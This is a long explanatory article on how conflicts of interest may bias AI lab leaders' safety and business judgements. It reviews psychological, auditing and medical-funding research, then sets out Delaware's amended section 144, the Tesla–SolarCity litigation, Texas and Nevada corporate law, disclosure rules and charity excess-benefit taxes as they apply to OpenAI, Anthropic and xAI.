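Psychological research shows fairly clearly that a private interest can shift the judgement of people who are trying to be fair, though it is less clear how much of the shift comes from money. If an AI lab leader knowingly cut tests short for money, messages that mentioned a funding round could expose it, but no such messages would exist if the leader sincerely believed that the model had been tested enough.

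### Taking a side

In one well-known set of experiments, volunteers played the two sides of a lawsuit over a road accident. The researchers assigned the roles at random, gave both sides the same case materials and asked them to negotiate a settlement. Each side tended to think a fair settlement was one that favoured it, and this bias made some negotiations fail, according to *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997). Because the roles were random, the bias must have come from the role a player was given.

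The bias seems to arise while people take in the evidence. Negotiations failed more often when the players knew their roles as they read the case, apparently because they read it in their own favour. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory and got largely similar results. Babcock and Loewenstein describe a similar bias in real negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania.

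Legal training doesn't remove this bias. Stark and Milyavsky write that earlier research found it in both lawyers and law students.

An AI executive who reads a safety report usually already knows that the company wants to release the model, much like someone who reads a case after learning which side to argue.

### Auditors and valuers

Auditors are a useful comparison because their profession requires them to be independent of the companies whose accounts they check. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) gave 139 auditors from one of the Big Four firms five hypothetical accounting problems to which accounting standards gave no clear answer. Half read that they were working for the company whose accounts they were judging, and the other half for an outside investor. Those working for the company approved its accounts 29 per cent of the time,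 compared with 21 per cent for the others.

Chance alone would produce a difference that large about 4 times in 100. When the auditors had to work out the right figures themselves, the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. But they had only a weak reason to be biased, since none of them had a real client. They also had reasons to be careful, because their consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias" and they had recently come from Arthur Andersen, which shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice.

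The auditors received no reward for accuracy. Moore and colleagues offered one in two further experiments, but the participants were people who had answered newspaper advertisements and campus flyers. Each experiment had 112 participants in groups of four, with a buyer and a seller of a company and an agent for each. After advising their side, the agents privately gave the researchers their own valuation of the company. They earned an extra $3 if it was within $3 million of the $14 million figure set by a panel of eight professors.

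In the first of these experiments, the sellers' agents privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million. The buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their valuations by about $130,000, but those valuations were $4.2 million below the professors' figure. In the second experiment, 57 per cent of the agents bet that they were within $1.5 million of the professors, but only 25 per cent were. Bias cost these agents money, which suggests they believed their valuations.

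Tying the agents' pay to their side's success made no significant difference to their private valuations. Agents on a flat $9 fee also leaned towards their side. The paper therefore does not prove that money corrupts judgement, but it was also a weak test of whether it does, because there were only nine or ten agents in each combination of role and pay, and a $1 million change in the sale price changed an agent's pay by only 50 cents.

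The result suggests that a chief executive with no shares in a lab could still judge its models too generously, just from promoting them every day. Giving up a role, as Altman did when he left Helion's board, may not remove the bias quickly either. The agents in these experiments stayed biased after the researchers asked them to step out of their roles and be impartial.

### Does it help to disclose the conflict?

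Disclosing a conflict of interest seems an obvious remedy, since people who know about it can treat the advice with more caution. Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested this in an experiment published in 2005. They asked 147 students to take part in a task that involved estimating the value of the coins in six jars. Half of the students were advisers, who examined each jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. The others saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, read an adviser's suggestion and earned more if their estimate was accurate.

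| What the advisers were paid for | Did the other student know? | Average advice | Advice compared with the adviser's private estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate estimates | Yes | $16.48 | Within $1 |
| High estimates | No | $20.16 | $3.32 higher |
| High estimates | Yes | $24.16 | More than $7 higher |

The jars held $18.16 on average. Students who knew about the conflict discounted the advice by up to $2.50 more than those who didn't, but the advice they received was $4 higher. The students who knew made less accurate estimates and earned less money.

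Advisers might exaggerate because they expect listeners to discount their advice, or because they feel less obliged to be fair to someone who knows about their conflict of interest. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, examined both explanations in follow-up experiments. The second explanation is a form of moral licensing, in which behaving well makes people feel freer to behave badly afterwards. The wider evidence for moral licensing is mixed. *Three Attempts to Replicate the Moral Licensing Effect* reports three failed attempts to reproduce a well-known result, the largest with 940 people. A meta-analysis of 115 experiments, *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect*, found that the effect was stronger when participants were being observed.

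The main finding has held up better than this explanation for it. Sah repeated the main 2011 experiment, in which advisers made recommendations about house prices, and again found that they gave more biased advice after disclosing a conflict. Disclosure had little or no effect on the estimates made by the people receiving the advice. But when Sah combined the results with those of the original study, disclosure had left these people financially worse off.

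People also find it hard to ignore a number once they have heard it, even if they distrust its source. In another of Cain's experiments, 112 students estimated figures such as the population of the United States, then 281 million, after seeing a suggested figure that was 50 per cent too high or too low. Warning them that the suggestion came from someone who wanted a high or low answer made no significant difference. A director who heard the $35 billion valuation in the Helion proposal would have faced the same difficulty, because knowing that Altman would gain from a high valuation doesn't tell a director what the right one is.

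Other experiments have found that disclosure reduces bias, for example when listeners get feedback on the advice or can punish bad advisers. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that these experiments made lies unrealistically easy to spot. Some advisers gave figures outside a range that they knew to be correct, so feedback exposed them. Cain is defending his own earlier work, but how easily a lie can be spotted matters for AI. If a chief executive falsely told the board that a model had passed a test, someone could check, but it would be much harder to show that the chief executive was dishonest, or even wrong, in calling the remaining risk acceptable.

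The students in the coin experiment were anonymous to each other, whereas directors may work with a chief executive for years and learn whose estimates to trust. That should help, but Deck and Tracy found in *Keeping a Clean Reputation* that compulsory disclosure can make matters worse even when advisers have reputations to protect. They suggest that disclosure may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients, but a board has only one chief executive. Directors may also be reluctant to reject advice after a disclosure because rejecting it would look like an accusation. Cain and Banker describe experiments in which people felt this pressure, but less so when they could reject the advice unobserved.

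Public disclosure may work better because it can discourage a company from making a deal. In 2006 the SEC began requiring public companies to describe their policies on related-party transactions. Lu reports in *Economic consequences of corporate governance disclosure* that large American companies then made significantly fewer of these deals, especially companies with weak monitoring.

### Who pays for medical research

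Medical research offers evidence from working experts with much more money at stake. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues, covers 75 papers that compared company-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with studies funded by other sources. In the table, a risk ratio of 1.27 means an outcome was 27 per cent more common in the company-funded studies.

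| Outcome | Risk ratio | 95 per cent confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results favoured the treatment's effectiveness | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Overall conclusions favoured the treatment | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Results on harms favoured the treatment | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Conclusions agreed with the results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

If half of the independently funded studies found that a treatment worked, about 64 per cent of the company-funded ones would. Cochrane rated the evidence for this ratio as moderate quality and the evidence on the studies' conclusions as low quality. The results on harms are the most relevant to AI safety, but they come from only four papers, and the confidence interval is too wide to show whether funding had any effect.

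Careless methods don't seem to explain why company-funded studies have better results. These studies were about as good as the others on most standard measures of quality, and better at blinding (hiding who received which treatment). Companies may compare their products with weak alternatives, or mainly fund trials of treatments that are likely to work. Funding such trials would by itself lead to better results, even if every researcher was impartial.

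That explanation fits the last row less well, because that row concerns whether a study's conclusions match its own results. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies*, a meta-analysis of animal research on cholesterol drugs, found a similar mismatch. The studies without industry money found larger benefits, yet 95 per cent of the industry-funded studies reached favourable conclusions, compared with 75 per cent of the others. That difference in conclusions fell just short of statistical significance. The equivalent in an AI lab would be sound safety tests followed by an overly reassuring summary for the board.

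The pattern is common in medicine but not universal. *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials* lists 11 studies of surgical research. Five found a link between funding and results, and six did not. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that results favoured the sponsor in 92 per cent of trials funded only by industry and 80 per cent of those with mixed funding. Successful trials probably attract more citations, which may be why both figures are so high.

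### Companies that deal with insiders

*Valuation of firms that disclose related party transactions* (Kohlbeck and Mayhew) used data on 1,500 large American companies in 2001 and found that investors valued companies that disclosed related-party transactions significantly lower than companies that didn't. *Are Related Party Transactions Red Flags?* (Kohlbeck and Mayhew, 2017) later found that companies that disclosed these transactions were also more likely to have to correct their published accounts.

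Neither result shows that the deals caused the harm. A struggling company might turn to insiders because nobody else will do business with it. Jorgensen and Morley (2017), in *Discussion of "Are Related Party Transactions Red Flags?"*, suggest that auditors may look harder at companies with insider deals and therefore find more mistakes.

The timing of a deal seems to matter more than the total value of a company's insider deals. In *Not All Related Party Transactions (RPTs) Are the Same*, Ryngaert and Thomas (2012) found no general link between that total and either profitability or market value relative to assets. In their study, deals made before the other party became related to the company were harmless at worst, but those made afterwards were associated with lower profits and a greater risk of financial distress. Share prices also fell when companies first disclosed these later deals.

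By this test, Altman's main dealings belong to the riskier group, because he had invested in Helion and Cerebras years before OpenAI signed contracts with them. The lease that xAI signed with Valor in April 2026 also belongs to that group, because Valor's founder was already on the board of xAI's parent, SpaceX. Broadcom negotiated its chip lease with Anthropic months before it bought shares in the November offering, so that agreement would belong to the safer group if Broadcom counted as a related party at all. The test is based on averages across many companies, so it justifies a closer look at a deal but can't show that the deal was unfair.

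Founder-led companies may need particular attention. Kohlbeck, Lee and colleagues found in *Do related party transactions affect family firm valuations?* (2023) that family firms led by their founders were more likely than other firms to make related-party transactions. Investors usually pay a premium for founder-led family firms, but they paid a smaller one when the firms disclosed such transactions.

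Research from outside the United States also mostly links insider deals with worse outcomes, according to El-Helaly's 2018 review, *Related-party transactions*. Much of it comes from China, where listed companies typically have a controlling stockholder and small investors have little legal protection. Control of these companies is more like that of Musk's SpaceX than that of OpenAI. El-Helaly cautions that the research hasn't shown that the deals caused the worse outcomes, and that some types of deal appear harmless.

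A stricter standard for auditing related-party transactions, which the US audit regulator adopted in 2014, provides somewhat better evidence. *Economic Consequences of AS 18* (Hope, Lu and Peng, 2025) found that companies then made fewer of these deals and became less likely to have to correct their accounts, with larger effects at smaller companies. Better auditing might have reduced the errors even if companies had made just as many of these deals, so this doesn't settle the question of cause either.

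### How far does this apply to an AI executive?

The best-supported finding is that taking a side biases people's judgement of ambiguous evidence. Randomised experiments found this with students, members of the public and working auditors, and the version involving a lawsuit has been replicated. The finding that disclosure makes advisers more biased is based on fewer laboratory experiments. Most of them were small, and each average may come from only a couple of dozen advisers. Many studies have established a link between industry funding and favourable results, but its causes are disputed.

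AI executives have far more money at stake than the people in the experiments. The valuers could earn $3 for an accurate answer, whereas Altman's Helion holding has been worth more than $4 billion. Larger sums might strengthen the bias, but they might also attract more scrutiny and make people more careful. The medical evidence suggests that high stakes and professional training don't remove the bias.

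A biased estimate won't always change a decision. Suppose a lab releases models only when it puts the chance of a serious accident below 1 per cent, and its chief executive unknowingly underestimates every risk by a third. If an impartial estimate would be 5 per cent, the chief executive's would be about 3.3 per cent, and the lab would still hold the model back. But an impartial estimate of 1.2 per cent would become 0.8 per cent, and the lab would release the model. In this example, the bias changes the decision only when the impartial estimate is between 1 and 1.5 per cent. Estimates in that range may be common, though, if labs stop making a model safer as soon as it meets their standard.

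Most safety decisions involve more than one person. Colleagues with different interests could correct a leader's bias, but those who own shares in the same lab may well have it too. The experiments tested individual judgements, so they don't show how a board or a safety committee would behave. But the companies in the related-party studies had boards, and their later insider deals were still associated with worse results.

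The bias should also depend on which decisions a person's interest affects. Running a lab gives a leader a side in arguments about how long to test its models, while a stake in a power company mostly doesn't. So the experiments give more reason to worry about how leaders judge their own labs' models than about most of their outside holdings.

A lab could test for this bias by giving two groups of its safety researchers the same test results and comparing their estimates of the risk. It would tell one group that the model was the lab's own and the other that it was a competitor's. Carnegie Mellon University describes research that took a similar approach with doctors and financial planners, whose views of conflict-of-interest rules depended partly on whether the rules applied to their own profession.

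## What does corporate law require of a conflicted leader?

OpenAI's business and Anthropic are both incorporated in Delaware, so Delaware law governs their directors' duties wherever their offices are. When a leader has a conflict of interest in a deal, Delaware's courts look mainly at who approved it, how the two sides negotiated it and what the company paid. They do not rely on the leader's sincerity, because people with a conflict of interest often believe they are being fair.

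### How closely a judge will look

Directors and officers owe their company a duty of loyalty, which means putting its interests before their own. Delaware law doesn't forbid them to have a conflict of interest, or even to sell things to the company. But a conflict can affect how closely a judge examines the deal if a stockholder sues.

Under the business judgment rule, judges start by presuming that directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed they were helping the company. If a lab's independent directors pay $3 billion for a data centre that turns out to be worth half as much, a stockholder who sues them will normally lose.

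A judge may drop that presumption if a controlling stockholder (an owner with enough votes or influence to decide what the company does) gains something from the deal that other owners don't. The judge may also drop it if most of the directors who approved the deal had a conflict, acted in bad faith or were grossly negligent. The judge then applies entire fairness, the strictest test in Delaware law, and the defendants usually have to prove that both the process and the price were fair.

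A fair process depends on who proposed the deal and when, how the two sides negotiated, what the directors knew, and how they and the stockholders approved it. A fair price is any price within a reasonable range. Judges weigh process and price together, and price usually matters most. But *In re Tesla Motors, Inc. Stockholder Litigation* (Slights, 2022), the trial judge's ruling on Tesla's purchase of SolarCity, cites earlier decisions holding that coercion, fraud or a secret conflict can make a deal unfair even at a price within that range.

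The choice of test often decides the case. A judge can dismiss a case under the business judgment rule before trial, but a company that has to prove fairness usually needs witnesses, valuations and years of litigation.

### What Senate Bill 21 changed

Companies can now avoid such a trial by following section 144 of the Delaware General Corporation Law. The section used to do much less. *Finding Safe Harbor* (Rohrbacher, Zeberkiewicz and Uebler, 2020) explains that legislators adopted it only to stop courts from invalidating a deal just because a director had an interest in it. Judges still had to decide which test to apply.

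Senate Bill 21, which became law on 25 March 2025, turned section 144 into a set of safe harbours. If a company takes the required steps, a stockholder cannot use the conflict to undo the deal or win damages from the company's leaders. The table lists the steps set out in the Delaware General Assembly's *Senate Substitute No. 1 for Senate Bill No. 21* (2025).

| Type of deal | Steps that protect it |
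|---|---|
| With a director or officer, or a company in which they have an interest | Approval by disinterested directors or by disinterested stockholders |
| With a controlling stockholder | Approval by a committee of disinterested directors that can negotiate and refuse, or by disinterested stockholders |
| A controlling stockholder buys out the other owners | Approval by both the committee and the disinterested stockholders |

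A deal made without these steps is still legally protected if it was fair to the company and its stockholders. Mayer Brown's *Delaware Law Alert* (2025) calls this the "fairness fallback".

Directors who approve a deal must know the material facts about it, including any part the conflicted leader played in proposing or negotiating it. They must also act in good faith and without gross negligence. If most directors have a conflict, a committee of at least two disinterested directors must approve the deal.

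The law does not require recusal. A chief executive who owned part of another company, as Altman owned part of Reddit, could negotiate with it and keep the protection as long as the directors knew about both the stake and the chief executive's role in the negotiations. Recusal is still safer because it leaves less to disclose and less to dispute in court.

An owner counts as a controlling stockholder if they have a majority of the votes for directors or the right to choose most of the board. An owner with at least a third of the votes also counts if they have authority to manage the business and as much power in practice as a majority owner. A founder with a quarter of the votes and no right to choose most of the board does not count, even if the directors defer to them. By this definition, Altman, who has no direct shares, is not a controlling stockholder of OpenAI, but its nonprofit parent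 probably is.

Before Delaware amended Section 144, a controlling stockholder generally needed approval from both a committee and the other stockholders to avoid the entire fairness test. Klehr Harrison's *Delaware Supreme Court Affirms Validity of Amendments to Section 144* (2026) describes the amendments as a response to rulings such as *Match Group*, which had widened the use of that test.

Stockholder votes are also easier to win now. Micheletti, Parker and Rosenello (2026), in *New Day, New Rules*, explain that the old standard could require a majority of all shares held by disinterested owners, but the new one requires only a majority of the votes they cast. If these owners hold 100 million shares and vote 60 million of them, the company needs just over 30 million votes in favour instead of just over 50 million.

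At a listed company, a judge must also presume that a director is disinterested if the board has found that the director meets the stock exchange's independence tests. A stockholder can rebut this presumption only with "substantial and particularized facts". The first ruling on it came in June 2026 in *Ayers v. Foley*, a dispute over directors' pay and a $50 million share grant to a company's founder. The court held that bare allegations about directors' fees, shared board seats, business relationships and joint investments in sports teams did not rebut the presumption, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *First Court of Chancery Decision Interpreting New DGCL Amendments Provides Greater Certainty* (2026).

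This presumption would help the directors of Anthropic, whose shares have traded on the Nasdaq since November 2026, but not those of OpenAI, which is still private. It could matter a great deal in an industry where the same people often invest together, because a director who had backed an unrelated start-up alongside the chief executive would probably still count as disinterested.

Senate Bill 21 also limits what stockholders can find out before they sue. They can inspect board minutes, the papers directors received and the questionnaires directors fill in about their independence. To get emails, they must prove a "compelling need" with clear and convincing evidence. If a leader cut a model's tests short to help a supplier raise money, the minutes might record only that the tests were complete, and the messages explaining why the leader cut them short would be harder to get.

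Micheletti and colleagues, whose law firm advises companies, welcome the new rules because they make outcomes more predictable and reduce needless litigation. But the rules also rely more on directors' independence while making that independence harder to challenge.

### The challenge in *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy*

Clearway Energy, a power company, bought an asset from its majority owner in April 2024. A committee of directors whom the board considered independent approved the purchase, but the stockholders did not vote on it, according to the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Certification of Questions of Law* (2025). A stockholder sued in 2025, arguing that the deal was unfair. The committee's approval alone probably would not have been enough to avoid entire fairness review under the old rules, but it could be under the new ones.

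The stockholder argued that the new rules violated Delaware's constitution, which protects the powers of the Court of Chancery, where the state's company disputes begin. On the stockholder's account, legislators take away part of that court's power when they stop it from awarding damages or undoing a deal. On 27 February 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, reasoning that the Court of Chancery still hears these claims and merely applies a different standard to them, according to Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Rejects Constitutional Challenges to DGCL Safe Harbor Amendments* (2026).

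The stockholder also objected to applying a 2025 law to a 2024 deal. The justices doubted that anyone has a right to keep the old standard, and found that the change served a legitimate purpose in any case. They ruled only on whether the law was valid and did not decide whether Clearway had overpaid.

The new rules apply to deals of any date, except in court cases already pending on 17 February 2025, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *A Guide for Boards Evaluating Conflicted Transactions Under the Amended Delaware Law* (2025). Tesla shareholders sued over xAI in June 2024, so the old law should still govern their case.

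### Taking a chance that belongs to the company

Under the corporate opportunity rule, leaders breach their duty of loyalty if they take for themselves a business opportunity that belongs to the company. The classic Delaware case is *Guth v. Loft*, from 1939. Charles Guth ran Loft, a sweet maker with a chain of shops, and used its money and staff to build up Pepsi-Cola for himself. The court made him hand over his Pepsi shares to Loft.

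When a leader personally takes a business opportunity, judges consider whether the company could afford it, whether it was in the company's line of business, whether the company already had some claim to it, and whether taking it put the leader in conflict with the company. A leader who is unsure can offer the opportunity to the board first. If the directors know the facts and turn it down, the leader is usually free to take it.

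A claim over Altman's investment in Helion would be weak under this rule. He first invested before or around the time OpenAI was founded, and OpenAI was not in the business of developing fusion. A claim would be much stronger against a lab leader who bought shares in a chip start-up while the lab was considering buying the whole company. Brockman held Cerebras shares when OpenAI was discussing buying the company, but if he bought them before the talks began, he took nothing from OpenAI.

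The Tesla shareholders' claim that Musk should have built xAI inside Tesla fits the rule better, because Tesla had its own AI business. They want him to give Tesla his xAI shares, much as Guth had to give up Pepsi. Delaware law also lets a company waive in advance its claim to certain kinds of business opportunity, and SpaceX's charter, under Texas law, has a similar provision for Musk.

### How Musk won the SolarCity case

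In 2016 Tesla bought SolarCity, a solar panel company founded by Musk's cousins, for Tesla shares worth about $2.6 billion when it announced the deal. Musk was Tesla's chief executive and chairman and owned about 22 per cent of its stock. He was also SolarCity's chairman and largest stockholder, with 21.9 per cent.

Musk's stakes in Tesla and SolarCity were almost equal, so he had little to gain from a high price alone. The stronger reason for suspicion was that SolarCity was short of cash and he had an interest in rescuing it. One of SolarCity's loans required an average monthly cash balance of about $116 million, and its managers feared that cash could fall to $35 million, according to the appeal ruling, *In Re Tesla Motors, Inc. Stockholder Litigation* (Valihura, 2023). SpaceX had also bought $255 million of SolarCity's bonds.

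The stockholders who sued argued that six of Tesla's seven directors had conflicts. Musk's brother Kimbal had borrowed against his SolarCity shares. Brad Buss had been SolarCity's finance chief until that February, and about 45 per cent of his wealth came from Musk and his companies. Antonio Gracias, whose firm now leases chips to xAI, sat on both boards. Two other directors ran investment funds that owned SolarCity shares. Only Robyn Denholm had no serious conflict.

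Slights found many flaws in the process. Musk told his cousin Lyndon Rive that Tesla would buy SolarCity, and later that Tesla would lend it money, before Tesla's board had agreed to either. He had Tesla's finance chief analyse a purchase without the board's knowledge, helped choose the lawyers and often spoke to Evercore, the bank advising Tesla, outside board meetings. He also explained to the board why Tesla might need to offer a 30 per cent premium, more than Evercore recommended. Nobody could explain why Tesla had not formed a committee of independent directors to negotiate.

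But the board had also resisted Musk. It put off the purchase in February and March 2016, refused to make the loan, and insisted on a right to walk away if SolarCity broke the terms of its debts. Denholm led the negotiations. When Evercore's checks revealed how serious SolarCity's cash problems were, the directors used this to negotiate a price below their original range. Tesla also made the deal conditional on a vote of its disinterested stockholders, and nearly 85 per cent of the votes cast were in favour.

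SolarCity's shares closed at $21.19 just before Tesla announced its offer. Tesla completed the deal with shares worth $20.35 for each SolarCity share, so it paid no premium over the earlier price. The premium had been 14 per cent when the companies signed the agreement.

The stockholders sought more than $13 billion, according to *Entire Fairness Can be Satisfied Without Use of a Special Committee* (Weinstein, Richter and Epstein, 2023). They based their case on the claim that SolarCity was insolvent and worth nothing, so any price was too high. Slights called that valuation "incredible on its face". SolarCity was short of cash, but it had customers under long contracts, and banks would still lend to it.

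The judge assumed that entire fairness applied, without deciding whether Musk controlled Tesla. He ruled in 2022 that Musk had met that standard, mainly because the price was fair. The other directors had already settled for $60 million, which insurance paid.

The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the verdict in 2023, although it found mistakes in the reasoning about price. SolarCity's share price on 21 June 2016 was a poor measure of its value because investors did not know about some problems that Tesla later discovered, according to Dechert's *Delaware Supreme Court Affirms Tesla’s Acquisition of SolarCity as “Entirely Fair”*. But the trial judge had other evidence, including Evercore's valuation, SolarCity's expected cash flows and the benefits of combining the companies. The stockholders' only theory of the price at trial was that SolarCity was insolvent, and that claim failed.

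Musk's win is therefore weaker support for his conduct than it seems. The judge would have faced a harder question if the stockholders had argued that SolarCity was worth somewhat less than Tesla paid, rather than nothing. Slights called the case "a parable of unnecessary peril" and wrote that Musk should have stepped away from the board's discussions entirely.

Under the new section 144, Musk's 22 per cent stake would be too small to make him a controlling stockholder. An informed stockholder vote would have been enough to protect the deal, so the trial might have been about what the stockholders knew rather than the price. The new law is stricter about committees. It requires at least two directors, while Slights suggested that Tesla could have used a committee of one, presumably Denholm.

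### A power contract, step by step

Suppose a private Delaware lab has seven directors. Its chief executive owns no shares in the lab but owns a third of a power company. He or she wants the lab to buy electricity from that company for $1.3 billion over ten years. Other suppliers would charge $1 billion for the same amount.

The chief executive has a conflict of interest because a third of the extra $300 million (about $100 million before costs and taxes) would belong to them as an owner of the power supplier. They have no votes and no right to choose directors, so the rules for ordinary directors and officers apply. If one other director has invested in the supplier, five directors are disinterested. The full board can decide, but at least three of those five must vote in favour.

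If those three know about the stake and have seen the cheaper bids, they may still choose this supplier because they think it is more likely to deliver on time. A stockholder who sues will then probably lose without a judge deciding whether $1.3 billion was fair. The stockholder would have to show that the directors acted in bad faith or were grossly negligent, which is difficult when they had a sensible reason.

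If the chief executive hid the power company's plan to use the contract to raise money, the directors would not have known all the material facts, so their approval would not count. The lab could ask its disinterested stockholders to approve the contract, or the chief executive could try to prove that it was fair. Proving fairness would be difficult because the price was 30 per cent above the market price, and the chief executive might have to repay the $300 million. Section 144 also leaves stockholders free to sue an outsider, such as the power company, that knowingly helped a director breach their duty.

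A claim that the lab overpaid belongs to the lab, so before a court will hear it, a stockholder must usually either ask the board to sue or show that the directors cannot consider that request impartially. At a listed lab, the presumption of independence makes it harder to show that directors are not impartial.

### Texas and Nevada

After a Delaware judge struck down Musk's $56 billion pay package at Tesla, SpaceX moved its legal home from Delaware to Texas in February 2024, and Tesla followed that June. xAI began as a Nevada company in 2023. According to Cooley, many people saw Delaware's Senate Bill 21 as an attempt to keep companies that were thinking of leaving the state.

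A Texas law passed in May 2025 gives the directors and officers of listed companies a stronger version of the business judgment rule. A stockholder who sues them must both overcome the presumption in their favour and prove fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of the law or an act beyond the company's powers. A company can also ask a court to confirm in advance that the directors reviewing a deal are independent.

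Texas also lets listed companies require shareholders to hold a minimum stake, alone or as a group, before suing on the company's behalf. The company can set that minimum as high as 3 per cent of its shares, and Tesla adopted the full 3 per cent that month. At a company worth $1 trillion, that means $30 billion of shares. The pension funds that sued over SolarCity would probably have fallen far short. SpaceX goes further by sending shareholders' disputes to arbitration.

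In Nevada, directors and officers owe damages only if a stockholder proves intentional misconduct, fraud or a knowing violation of the law, even when they had a conflict of interest. A 2025 law also narrowed the duties of controlling stockholders there, who now mainly have to avoid pressuring directors to breach their duties.

Under either state's rules, Musk would not have had to prove that Tesla paid a fair price for SolarCity. The possibility of having to prove this at trial gives directors a reason to negotiate hard, which benefits even shareholders who never sue. That benefit remains even though, as supporters of these laws could point out, Musk did prove the price was fair, after seven years, an eleven-day trial and great expense.

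### What a company has to publish

Stockholders can challenge a deal only if they know about it. Item 404, the SEC rule with the $120,000 threshold, also requires listed companies to identify any reported deal that their related-party transaction policy didn't require anyone to review, or for which they didn't follow that policy. Investors may learn more from these disclosures than from the policy itself.

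The accounting standard ASC 850 requires companies to describe material related-party transactions, including the amounts, in the notes to their accounts. It has no fixed threshold, so a $1 million contract with a director's firm might be too small to appear in a large lab's accounts even though Item 404 covers it. A company may state in its accounts that a deal was on the terms strangers would have agreed to only if it can support the claim. This could be one reason SpaceX gave an assurance about its terms with Tesla but not about Valor's leases.

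Nasdaq requires a listed company's audit committee, or another group of independent directors, to review related-party transactions. It uses Item 404's definition of these transactions, so a chief executive whose only interest in a supplier is a stake of under 10 per cent might avoid both this review and disclosure. Section 144 has no such cut-off. A stake worth billions would almost certainly count as a material interest, so a Delaware company would still need proper approval to protect the deal.

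Companies in which one person or group holds more than half of the votes for directors don't need a mostly independent board or independent pay and nominations committees under Nasdaq's rules. They still need an independent audit committee and a review of related-party transactions. Independent directors would therefore have to review any new lease between SpaceX and Valor, though Musk could replace those directors.

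A private lab has to publish very little. It need not show its accounts to anyone except its lenders and investors. When it sells shares privately, it usually files a short notice called Form D, which names its directors and executives and states how much of the money will go to them. The form does not cover what they own elsewhere. A lab that files a confidential draft S-1, as OpenAI has done, need not publish the draft until 15 days before it starts presenting the offering to investors.

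### Safety falls outside these rules

If the lab in the example paid a fair $1 billion for its electricity and the board approved the contract properly, a stockholder would have no case over it, even if the fixed payments later discouraged the directors from pausing training of a dangerous model.

The duty of loyalty covers more than contracts, so a stockholder could in principle sue a chief executive who released a model early to help a supplier the executive partly owned. But the claim would be for the lab's losses. If the release made money for the lab but harmed hospital patients, the stockholder would have little to recover. The patients could not bring this claim, because they own no shares in the lab. They might bring a separate claim for their injuries, but they would have to prove different things.

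A leader's shares in the lab itself don't usually count as a conflict, because Section 144's definition of a material interest excludes benefits that go to all stockholders. A leader with $30 billion of the lab's shares could vote for a hasty release that raised the share price and still count as disinterested.

Directors also have a duty to monitor the company's central risks, and directors of a public benefit corporation must consider its public purpose. But the rules on conflicted deals protect the company and its owners, and none of them requires anyone to consider whether a deal affected safety. Item 404, for example, would require a listed lab to disclose a $130,000 consulting contract with a director's son, but not its chief executive's decision to halve the testing of a new model.

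## What do nonprofit and public-benefit rules add?

A charity has no owners, so its directors must serve its purpose and the people it exists to help. For the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI's business, those people are "all of humanity". Delaware's attorney general represents them, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). A public official can therefore act for people who own no shares in the lab, which partly fills a gap in ordinary company law. But most charity rules protect a charity's money, and OpenAI's business, rather than the charity, signs contracts with companies that OpenAI's leaders partly own.

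Anthropic and SpaceX are not charities, so these rules don't apply to them. OpenAI's business and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, whose directors have looser duties to the public than charity directors do.

### Taxing the insider

A US charity can lose its tax exemption if any of its net earnings go to insiders, a practice lawyers call private inurement. It may pay its president or buy from a director's firm if the price is fair. But losing the exemption mainly hurts the charity and the people it helps. In 1996 Congress added section 4958 to the tax code, which taxes the insider instead.

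The tax applies to an "excess benefit", the amount by which what a charity gives an insider exceeds in value what it gets back. The law calls the insider a "disqualified person", which the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) defines as anyone who could exercise substantial influence over the charity at any time in the five years before the deal. Voting directors count automatically. So do close relatives, and companies in which disqualified persons together have more than 35 per cent control, according to Adler & Colvin's *Excess Benefit Transactions* (2017). Founders and large donors may count too, depending on the circumstances.

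Altman is a disqualified person because he sits on the Foundation's board, and Brockman may be one as a co-founder. Helion's status is less certain. Altman owned about 30.6 per cent of it at the end of 2025, so if his votes match his shares, his stake alone leaves Helion just short of the limit, but adding Brockman's shares could put it over.

Section 4958 imposes three taxes, according to the IRS. Suppose a charity overpays a power company by $300 million, and the charity's chief executive owns a third of the company. If the excess benefit is the chief executive's share of the overpayment, it is $100 million.

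| Who pays | Rate | Amount in this example |
|---|---|---|
| The insider | 25 per cent of the excess benefit | $25 million |
| An insider who doesn't repay the excess benefit in time | A further 200 per cent | $200 million |
| Managers who knowingly approved the deal | 10 per cent, up to $20,000 per deal for all of them together | $20,000 |

If the chief executive owned 36 per cent of the power company, the company would be a disqualified person. The whole $300 million would be an excess benefit, and the first tax would be $75 million. The tax on managers would still be $20,000, which gives the directors of a rich charity very little reason to be careful.

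A charity can make a deal with an insider harder to challenge by having people with no conflict of interest approve it in advance, base their decision on data about comparable deals, and promptly record their reasons in writing. The IRS must then presume the price was reasonable unless it has enough evidence to the contrary. The insider may answer the board's questions but must stay out of the debate and the vote.

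These steps include comparing prices, which Delaware's section 144 doesn't specifically require directors to do. In a deal like OpenAI's with Reddit, the directors would have needed to know what other AI companies were paying for similar data. But the steps concern approval, so they would not have stopped Altman from negotiating.

### Do the tax rules reach OpenAI's business?

*Internal Revenue Code Section 4958* covers benefits that a charity provides "directly or indirectly". Under Treasury regulations, a charity can provide a benefit indirectly through a company it controls. If the company has stock, control means owning more than half of it by votes or value.

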